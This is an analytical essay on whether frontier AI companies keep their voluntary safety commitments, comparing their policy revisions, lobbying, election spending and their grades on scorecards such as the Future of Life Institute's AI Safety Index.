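Google explained its new military policy on the day it changed it. People disagree about how much credit a company deserves for that.

Defenders can point out that companies usually reserve the right to change their commitments. Google's 2018 principles mentioned a willingness to adapt, and the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain why. A rule that looked sensible in 2023 may prove useless or harmful. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that if companies could never loosen their rules, they would have to avoid strict ones.

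The case against allowing such changes is that a policy to stop is needed only when the company would rather continue. If the company can rewrite the policy then, it may as well not have written it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers made a similar complaint when they called the weakened pause pledges a "moving goalpost". Mowshowitz has sympathy for this side too. He thinks companies should honour thresholds even when they believe a particular case shouldn't count, and should need much stronger reasons to loosen a rule when a pending event prompts the change.

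The critics are right about changes made at the last minute, and the defenders are right about many of the others.

Anthropic weakened a security commitment shortly before first applying it. On 14 May 2025 it changed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered theft by some employees with access to systems that handle model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it was applying the standard for the first time. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drew attention to the change. The change may have been sensible, since it is very hard to defend against staff who need access to do their jobs, but that was just as true when Anthropic wrote the stricter version.

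Advance notice gives people time to object or make other plans. OpenAI removed its ban on military use without pointing out the change, and the public learned of it from The Intercept, a news site. Google explained its reasons publicly, but only after its decision was final.

A company's reasons for not keeping a promise are more convincing if they include something it has learned since making it, such as that its tests don't measure the danger in question. Competition is usually a weaker reason, because the company usually knew it had competitors when it made the promise.

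A company that has already benefited from a promise owes more to the people who relied on it. Google adopted its 2018 principles after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage. Some of them presumably stayed because of the principles. They could still leave when Google dropped the principles' weapons ban almost seven years later, but Google had already benefited from their work.

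A fair rule is to count an open revision as a withdrawal if the company announces it well before the promise would apply, gives a reason that wasn't already available, and leaves people who relied on the promise time to respond. If the company makes the change just before the promise would apply, it counts as a breach, even if the company publishes it in full. By this rule, Anthropic's May 2025 change was a narrow breach. Its much larger February 2026 revision is harder to classify because outsiders couldn't tell how close its models were to the old thresholds.

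Companies could avoid most of these arguments by having stricter rules take effect immediately and looser ones only after, say, six months. Any model already in training would stay under the old rules. This would sometimes leave a company stuck with a bad rule for half a year, but that drawback is small compared with the benefit of being believed.

### What a kept promise proves

Suppose outsiders think it 50% likely that a company is reliable. Reliable companies keep 90% of their promises and unreliable ones keep 50%. A reliable company then has a 0.9³ = 0.729 chance of keeping three promises in a row, and an unreliable one has a 0.5³ = 0.125 chance. If the company keeps all three, the probability that it is reliable rises to:

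0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125) = 0.85, or 85%

Now suppose the promises were easy, so that reliable companies keep 95% of them and unreliable ones 90%. The chances of keeping three in a row are 0.857 and 0.729, and the same calculation gives:

0.857 / (0.857 + 0.729) = 0.54, or 54%

Keeping three easy promises has barely changed the estimate. The company would have to keep 33 easy promises in a row to raise it to 85%, a level it could reach by keeping three harder ones.

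The table adds a third kind of promise, so hard to keep that even reliable companies rarely do. Each figure is the updated probability that the company is reliable, starting from 50%.

| Kind of promise | Reliable companies keep | Unreliable companies keep | After one kept | After three kept | After one broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 90% | 51% | 54% | 33% |
| Costly | 90% | 50% | 64% | 85% | 17% |
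| Extremely costly | 10% | 5% | 67% | 89% | 49% |

These rates are invented, but they show why a kept promise is more informative when it was hard to keep. An unreliable company often wouldn't have kept it. Many of the promises AI companies have clearly kept were easy. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that a bounty program could exclude many problems with a company's models and still arguably meet the White House commitment. OpenAI's program did exclude them. Publishing a safety framework that already exists is even easier.

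Failing at something easy is more revealing. Google could have gained almost nothing in the estimate by publishing its model card on time, but it had a good deal to lose by being late. (A late promise is not as bad as a broken one, so the fall should be smaller than the table's drop from 50% to 33%.)

The bottom row applies to promises to stop alone while rivals continue. If hardly any company would keep such a promise, breaking it reveals very little about a company's character, and the estimate falls only from 50% to 49%. A regulator should still stop relying on such promises from any company.

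Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators probably belongs in the middle row. Anthropic had METR staff at work within five weeks, when an unreliable company could easily have spent the autumn discussing standards and funding. It deserves some credit for that, but less than it otherwise would, because METR had already been there in August.

The calculation counts each promise as a separate test. But if a company keeps three promises in one prosperous year, with no rival close behind, those conditions may explain why it kept all three, so the three promises are more like a single test.

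### How much of the record still applies

A company's record may predict less about its future conduct once the people who run or own it have changed. Sutskever and Leike were supposed to use the 20% of compute that OpenAI had pledged, and both left within a year. Anthropic built most of its record before it had public shareholders. Suppose outsiders think a company is 85% likely to keep its promises, and then its ownership changes. If they see a 40% chance that the change has made the old record irrelevant, in which case they would go back to 50%, their new estimate is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 50% = 71%.

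Companies can also edit the record of their promises. In early 2025 Anthropic removed the White House commitments from a page on its website, and the Midas Project noticed. Anthropic said it still stood by the commitments and would make this clearer on the site, but readers couldn't have known that from the page. Outsiders need dated copies of every policy, kept by someone other than the company, and should ask about a missing promise before calling it broken.

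The biggest gap in the record is that few of the demanding promises have come due. When Amodei said in early 2025 that Anthropic's commitments had held up, he also said its models were still at the second level of its safety scale, where the policy required fairly little. No company has publicly abandoned a model under the Seoul promise because it couldn't make the model safe enough, and outsiders don't know whether any company should have.

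A company and its evaluator may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

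## Calls for regulation compared with lobbying and business conduct

A company's call for regulation can be tested, even though it isn't a promise the company could break, because legislators eventually introduce relevant bills. A company that says it wants to be audited should support a bill that would require this, or at least give a good reason for opposing it.

### Matching a statement to a bill

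The bill has to resemble what the company asked for. A law on children's chatbots, for example, is no test of a call to license frontier models. Once there is a suitable bill, outsiders can compare four things with the original statement:

- **Public position.** Did the company endorse the bill, oppose it or keep quiet, and did it speak while the outcome was still open?
- **Private amendments.** What did it ask legislators to change? This is usually the best evidence, because a company can praise a bill in public while trying to remove the clause that matters. It is also the hardest to get, and often depends on a leak.
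- **Trade groups.** Did an association that the company helps fund lobby against the bill, so that the company didn't have to?
- **Political spending.** Did the company or its executives pay to elect people who would pass such a bill, or to defeat them?

An endorsement costs a company something only if it makes the bill more likely to pass. Suppose a bill would cost the company $100 million. If the company's endorsement raises the chance of passage from 10% to 12%, the expected cost is 0.02 × $100 million = $2 million, which a large company might pay for the good publicity. If the endorsement instead raises the chance from 45% to 60%, the expected cost is $15 million. Support for a bill that is unlikely to pass even with the endorsement is therefore weak evidence of a credible commitment.

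### OpenAI's call for licences

When Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, the European Union was writing its AI Act, which imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems. The following month, *Time* magazine published a white paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, an early language model, was not in itself high-risk. It also objected to an amendment that could have classed a system as high-risk for producing text or images that people might mistake for human work. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Altman had said that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't, then withdrew the threat within days.

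This does not by itself show hypocrisy. OpenAI wrote the white paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before the Senate hearing. Its licensing proposal also exempted the systems that existed in 2023, so someone could sincerely support the proposal and still tell EU officials that GPT-3 needed no special rules.

OpenAI's later conduct is harder to reconcile with the call for licences. In August 2024, when its models were much more capable, it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and made it easier to sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks. But in May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", although a licensing agency would presumably have required something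 similar. He may have changed his mind. He had also never said how capable a model must be to need a licence, so OpenAI could keep saying that no model needed one yet.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 was easier to support. An analysis for the California State Assembly described it as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, and legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits shortly before the final vote.

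Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 on 8 September 2025, before the vote. It said it would prefer a federal law but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The endorsement fitted the company's earlier position. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that Amodei had argued against a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws and for a national transparency standard. But Anthropic gave up little by endorsing the bill. It already published a safety framework, so the law would mostly oblige it to continue, while requiring the same of rivals that did less.

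OpenAI had made nearly the opposite proposal in March 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI wanted companies to be exempt from state rules on frontier model security if they voluntarily let a federal institute review their models. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said part of the incentive should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff". In August, with SB 53 pending, he asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed up to federal testing or the European code of practice. OpenAI did not publicly endorse the bill before Newsom signed it.

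Nathan Calvin, whose group Encode had sponsored SB 53, said OpenAI had also subpoenaed him for his communications about the bill. OpenAI replied that it was investigating who funded groups that had sided with Musk in his lawsuit against the company. That might explain why it would ask Calvin about funding, but it is a weaker explanation for asking about SB 53.

Google could stay quieter because two trade groups it belongs to, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, lobbied against the bill. Meta set up a California political committee that August to back candidates friendly to the AI industry.

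A year later, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported". OpenAI welcomed the law after Newsom signed it, when its support could no longer help the bill pass, so the phrase gives readers a misleading idea of what the company did in 2025.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act, a much harder test of companies' calls for regulation. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside verifier, who could see unredacted records at any time. The verifier would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, who could then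 suspend the model.

Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The company that skipped three months of tests to gain $200 million would face a fine of up to about $90 million. With a one-in-four chance of the violation being proved, the expected penalty would be $22.5 million. That is 90 times the expected penalty under SB 53, but still too little to deter the company unless its model could also be suspended.

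In September, OpenAI backed "parts of" the bill, including its audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment. Its private lobbying seems to have matched its public position. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September urging them to pass safety legislation.

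OpenAI's other positions that year were more mixed. In April it supported an Illinois bill that would have limited lawsuits over catastrophic harm against developers that had not acted recklessly and had published safety reports (Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026)). In June it published a blueprint for federal rules. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* found that the blueprint described preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, in far more detail than the methods for measuring danger. In July it endorsed a Massachusetts bill that did not go as far as the version Anthropic had endorsed, which required regular independent testing and let the state's attorney general sue, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

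In mid-September OpenAI, which supported the FRONTIER Act, was also the company most supportive of separate talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared those talks would let the industry police itself. A company that backs a strict bill in one chamber and a softer one in the other can take credit for the strict one whichever passes. The strict bill also had poor odds. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills that month. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act is evidence that its position had changed since 2025, but it does not show how hard the company would work to pass the bill.

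Anthropic's private position is better documented, because in October Politico published a leaked copy of a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for the government to be able to block dangerous models after third-party testing. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's contents and the reaction.

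| | Amodei's essay, June | Anthropic's draft, October | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vets private evaluators? | The government authorizes and inspects them | They register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | The Commerce Department licenses and oversees them |
| When can the government block a model? | When it poses unacceptable risks in any of four areas | When a risk of mass harm is foreseeable and imminent | When a risk of mass harm is present or impending |
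| Who makes the decision? | The government, with protections against arbitrary decisions | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | The Commerce Secretary, subject to court review |

The first row is the hardest to defend because Amodei had publicly called for evaluators to be inspected, but his company's draft left inspection out. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that without inspection, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

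The last row is easier to defend. By October the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic over a contract dispute, so the company had an unusually good reason to want a judge between itself and the executive branch. But persuading a judge would take longer than issuing an order, which matters if the danger is imminent.

Critics attacked the draft for also overriding state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic said its wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. On this point the draft was no weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which, as introduced, barred states from imposing new duties on the same three subjects.

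Soon afterwards, a Senate bill stalled over disagreements with Anthropic, according to a headline in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026), which cites Punchbowl. The headline doesn't show whether Anthropic was resisting a weak bill or protecting its own interests.

The trade groups have mostly avoided taking sides on the House bill. TechNet welcomed the "continued evolution of the conversation" without endorsing the text. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, wants federal law to override state laws. It opposed a broad AI law in Connecticut and asked the governor to veto it.

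Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan said on 19 November that the bill would become a federal minimum, leaving stricter state laws in force. The change should make companies' motives easier to judge, because a company that backed the bill for its audits has no reason to drop it now, while one that mainly wanted to escape state laws has lost most of its reason to support it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that states can be useful while Congress waits, so both should find the new version acceptable.

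### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a political group that wants a single, light national framework for AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its largest backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave $25 million with his wife. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

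In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own groups, which focus on state elections.

OpenAI says that Brockman's donations are personal. That distinction is fair legally, but less so for judging the company. Brockman signed the White House accord on OpenAI's behalf, and candidates who know who paid for the attacks on Bores may not care whether the money was personal or corporate. His donations make OpenAI's support for audits harder to believe.

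Anthropic's donation matches its public statements much better. But it was tiny compared with the $81 billion the company would raise in November, and a critic could say the company was buying influence over the rules. Election spending is also an imprecise guide to what a donor wants in a bill, because the advertisements are often about something else. An early one against Bores attacked his former work for Palantir, a data company with immigration-enforcement contracts. After the November elections, Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety ones well.

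### What the chemical industry stood to lose

Companies sometimes help write strict rules for themselves and then lobby for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors into commercial plants, since many ordinary chemicals can also be used to make weapons. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade group behind Responsible Care, spent years helping negotiators. Its members opened plants for trial inspections, including one in West Virginia in 1989, and the association advised on the treaty's text, especially on how to inspect plants without exposing trade secrets. It then lobbied the Senate, which ratified the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

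The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, and the association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. That was only about 1% of the industry's exports, but much more than the industry would have spent on praising the treaty.

This self-interest made the industry's support easier to believe. The chemical companies would have lost sales if the Senate had rejected the treaty, so they had a reason to want it ratified. A company that wanted only to look responsible could have endorsed the treaty while hoping it would fail. Good character is a less likely explanation for the support, given the same association's record with Responsible Care. The trial inspections also made the support more credible, because companies that had let inspectors in knew what they were agreeing to.

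Some people were still suspicious. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary who opposed the treaty, told the Senate that big companies cope well with regulation and that this helps keep smaller competitors out.

AI companies have at least two financial interests in regulation. Those operating in many states would save money if one federal law replaced a dozen different state laws, but a weak law would save them at least as much as a strong one. A company that already pays for embedded evaluators has a more useful interest, because it would gain if its rivals had to pay for them too. That makes Anthropic's support for mandatory evaluators more believable than its support for a federal law in general. Anthropic's draft is therefore disappointing, because evaluators who certify themselves would put less pressure on its rivals than the METR staff put on Anthropic.

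### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics now often raise Rumsfeld's objection against AI companies. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* describes a leaked draft of a presidential order that blamed state laws like California's on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The argument has four premises, some much better than others.

*Regulation hurts small companies more.* A $20 million audit would take 40% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million, but 0.4% for one that earns $5 billion. Many rules have this effect, and a size threshold largely solves the problem. The FRONTIER Act would require outside verifiers only for companies above $5 billion in revenue. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, quotes one of the sponsors saying that the bill would leave startups alone.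 Lighter duties would still apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Training at that scale will get cheaper every year, although officials could raise the threshold.

AI companies that ask for rules also try to write them, as OpenAI's white paper and Anthropic's draft bill show, but legislators do not always go along. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte spent seven weeks revising their first draft after criticism, mostly from outside the industry. *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office, quotes many groups that praised the result, none of them AI developers.

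The objection that the rules AI companies call for would burden their rivals is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn about the dangers of powerful open-weight models, and both sell closed models that compete with them. Masnick (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that when Nvidia organized a letter defending open weights in July 2026, OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence had become news, and Anthropic was the only major laboratory that did not sign. But regardless of who benefits from the argument, Amodei is right that a developer can't recall or repair a model once its weights are public.

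A company can gain from a rule and still be right about the danger, as the chemical companies were about nerve gas, so its interest in regulation doesn't show that its warnings are a pretext. If frontier companies saw regulation as protection from competition, it is strange that so much of the industry's election money went to people who want less regulation. Those who call the warnings a pretext have interests too. The White House, for example, wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

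The charge is more convincing when only existing companies benefit. The best example is a broad antitrust exemption that lets today's leaders agree on a common pace. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration objected to it in those terms. A bill that puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies would do little to protect them. It is therefore more useful to check what a bill requires of each company than to guess why an executive supports it.

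### "Not a safe AI company"

People who want strict rules also complain that companies' conduct doesn't match their words. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also point out that in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. More than a thousand people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they presumably disagreed about what Anthropic should do.

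Anthropic has long said it is betting that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to those who care less. It argues that being there lets its safety researchers work on the most capable models and lets the company influence its rivals and the law.

The argument that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful developers should build it, answers the charge of hypocrisy fairly well, because someone can consistently fear a technology and want it in careful hands. It is a much weaker answer to the charge of being unsafe, since Anthropic is partly responsible for the pace of development: competition from its models pushes rivals to go faster. And if Anthropic builds dangerous systems partly to gain influence over the law, then the laws it asks for are part of the case for its existence. By that standard, the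 leaked draft was a worse failure for Anthropic than it would have been for a company that had never claimed to be at the frontier for the public's benefit.

### Telling a reason from a pretext

Companies have three respectable defences when their conduct seems to contradict their calls for regulation.

AI companies may want regulation to be federal because fifty different audit regimes would waste effort and states have less access to secret intelligence about threats. A company that means this will support a federal bill at least as strict as the state law it opposes, and will accept the state law until the federal one is ready. Anthropic accepted state law in the interim in 2025. OpenAI's March 2025 offer met neither condition, because it would have replaced binding state laws with voluntary federal reviews. By July 2026, OpenAI was defending an approach in which states agree on common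 rules that Congress later adopts, which *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) calls "reverse federalism". This position is much better, but OpenAI took it only after preemption had failed badly in the Senate.

A company may also support the idea of a bill but object to its details. The Institute for Law & AI did this honestly with Trahan and Obernolte's first draft. It called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said it "should not be passed", and asked for narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. When the sponsors narrowed the preemption, Bullock called the new bill the best AI safety bill "ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", while still listing flaws. An honest objector says in advance which change would win their support, and then supports the bill when that change is made. Anthropic partly did this with SB 1047. It asked for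 amendments, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but never quite endorsed it. A company that finds a new objection each time legislators fix the last one is probably opposed to the whole idea.

The last defence is that the company changed its mind. Amodei says that transparency rules were right while the dangers were unclear, but that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, showed it was time for binding rules. In September, Lehane similarly cited a "recent jump in capabilities" as the reason for backing California bills that OpenAI had not endorsed before. Both pointed to something that had really changed. But when OpenAI backed the bills, they had already passed the legislature and needed only Newsom's signature, and the company was under heavy criticism for the attack on Hugging Face.

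A change of mind is more believable if the company also revises its positions on other bills that the same evidence affects. If models became so capable in 2026 that audits are now necessary, OpenAI should want them in Massachusetts as much as in Washington. Lehane says in his post that OpenAI now supports independent audits in Massachusetts. The next thing to check is whether it also supports letting the state's attorney general sue a company that ignores the audits.

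## Scorecards of company conduct: how they are made and what they show

Few legislators or journalists can spare the weeks it takes to compare a company's promises with its conduct and lobbying. Several organisations do this for them and publish scorecards, which turn evidence about company conduct into scores or grades. The results are easy to quote, but people can easily misread a grade such as Anthropic's C+ if they don't know what it measures.

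Some scorecards measure whether companies kept their promises, and others measure whether companies follow good practice, whatever they promised. The two kinds can give very different results. For example, a company that kept only six of ten demanding promises would lose points on the first kind, but could still rank highest on the second if it was the most careful company in the industry.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions about the White House promises

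Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that accepted the 2023 commitments, including eight that joined that September and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text. For example, they split the commitment to secure model weights into three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a program for detecting insider threats, and limits which staff can access the weights.

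The researchers then gathered what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A yes meant that they had found documents showing that the company did what the indicator describes, and a no meant only that they had found none. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363, or 76%. The paper calls this agreement substantial, though two people choosing yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The scorers often disagreed because the commitments are ambiguous, and all the researchers discussed the cases in dispute.

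OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%. The average was about 53% overall but only 17% on securing model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. These scores are from 2024, and companies have since released new models and rewritten their policies.

Some of the points were easy to get. All 16 companies got one for joining a forum to share information, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Watermarking had the highest average score of any commitment, 92%, but half of the companies got all four watermarking points despite making no models that generate audio or images. If such a company had 11 points in total, leaving out those four indicators would lower its score from 11/30 (37%) to 7/26 (27%).

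A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed a company's conduct. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some companies scored well by promising what they already did.

### Seven reviewers and nine companies

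The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades companies mostly on good practice. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, and sent nine companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies. Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew well, giving each company one grade per domain and deciding how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six results to get each company's overall score between 0 (F) and 4.3 (A+).

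| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
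| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers companies' plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers found that even the three leaders had no explicit strategy for this, and gave them credit mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers.

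The letter grades make small differences look large. OpenAI scored 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the headline result is that it fell from the C+ it received in the previous edition. If four reviewers graded one of the domains and one of them had given OpenAI a B (3.0) instead of a C+ (2.3), its overall score would have risen by 0.7 / 4 / 6 = 0.03, enough to keep the C+. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. The gaps between the top four companies' scores are much larger than these margins, so their order is more reliable than their letter grades.

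The reviewers found that the top four companies had retreated from their promises to pause, but no grade measures this separately. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got the highest grade for safety frameworks, because reviewers judged its framework the most detailed. Both judgments can be right, since a company can drop its most important promise and still have a better document than its rivals. The B- is therefore not evidence that Anthropic keeps its word.

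### Four other scorecards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to how often they enforce their rules for users. The average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

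SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, rates companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared 12 of them with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. A company that copied the best practice of any rival on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers read only the frameworks, so they measured how much companies promise and how firmly, not whether they do it. They also scored the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded its retreat in February 2026. (SaferAI last updated its online ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.)

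In February 2025, when the Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks fell due, The Midas Project (2025) released a Seoul Commitment Tracker. It found that most of the sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of companies that have published a policy, includes Meta. Both can be correct because the list records only that a policy exists, while the tracker also covers its content.

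The last of the four, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), assesses an accord that 27 technology companies signed in February 2024, with eight commitments against deceptive AI content in elections. It compares these commitments with what the companies had told a senator, posted on the accord's website, or told the centre when it asked. Only 12 of the 27 answered the centre. The report accepted the best of each company's accounts without checking it, yet still rated many commitments as only partly met. The social network X, for example, had written that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without describing anything they did.

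| Scorecard | What it measures | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Promises kept | Companies' public documents |
| Brennan Center | Promises kept | Companies' own accounts, taken on trust |
| The Midas Project | Promises kept, and how good the frameworks are | Published frameworks |
| Future of Life Institute | Good practice | Public documents, press reports, safety benchmarks and a survey |
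| Wan and colleagues | Good practice in disclosure | Public documents and reports from companies |
| Stelling and colleagues | Good practice in writing frameworks | Published frameworks only |

### Why OpenAI came first and second to last

OpenAI had the best score of 16 companies on the White House promises. On the 2025 transparency index, it came second to last among the six companies covered in all three editions. Grader bias is unlikely to explain the difference, because two researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, worked on both scorecards.

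The scorecards measure different things. The White House commitments are largely about testing models, sharing information on risks, and reporting what models can do, and by the end of 2024 OpenAI had published evidence that it was doing most of this. In the transparency index, 34 of the 100 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, the workers who produce some of it, computing power, energy and cost. The White House commitments include none of these, and companies are especially secretive about data and computing power. OpenAI could therefore keep most of its fairly modest commitments and still be secretive.

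Timing may also explain some of the gap. OpenAI's transparency score fell by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, though the researchers also changed many of the questions. IBM had the opposite gap, with the highest transparency score (95) but only 53% on the White House promises.

The order of Meta and Google DeepMind also differs between scorecards. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, at 21% to 20%, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind well ahead. The SaferAI team says it gives more credit for firm wording, and that Google DeepMind's framework relies heavily on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other scorecards also count safety research and reports on individual models, where Google DeepMind does better. The SaferAI score is more useful for judging whether Google has committed itself to anything.

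### When a company says nothing

Eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights, but a company with good security could score zero if it kept the details private to avoid helping thieves. Some of the eleven also barely develop models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

How much silence reveals depends on how likely a company would be to publish the evidence if it had any. Suppose half of all companies have a program to detect insider threats, and only one in five of those companies says so publicly. The chance that a silent company has such a program is:

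(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

Silence lowers the estimate only from 50% to 44%, but the scorecard records a zero. A scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws is different because outsiders have to know about it. If 95% of the companies with such a scheme announce it, the chance that a silent company has one is only about 5%. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on the commitment to reward such reports, and those zeros are much stronger evidence that the practice is missing than the zeros on security are.

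Wang and colleagues admit that companies may have kept promises without publishing any evidence, and that only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. They defend relying on published evidence because the companies made the promises publicly and say they support transparency. The method is also fair in one respect, because every company can raise its score by publishing more. Wang and colleagues add that at least one company had met each of the three indicators on weight security, so others could probably reveal more without helping anyone steal weights.

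That is a good reason to press companies for evidence, but a zero doesn't prove a broken promise. Under the six verdicts used for track records, most of these zeros would count as "impossible to tell". The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the same difficulty in its index. Companies control what they disclose, so the institute's staff often can't tell a secretive company from a careless one.

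### Points for paperwork

Scoring public documents tends to reward companies for producing them. In the White House scores, reporting on models accounts for seven of the 30 points and securing their weights for three. Reporting has more points because that commitment lists more items and so was split into more indicators, not because anyone decided it matters more than twice as much as security.

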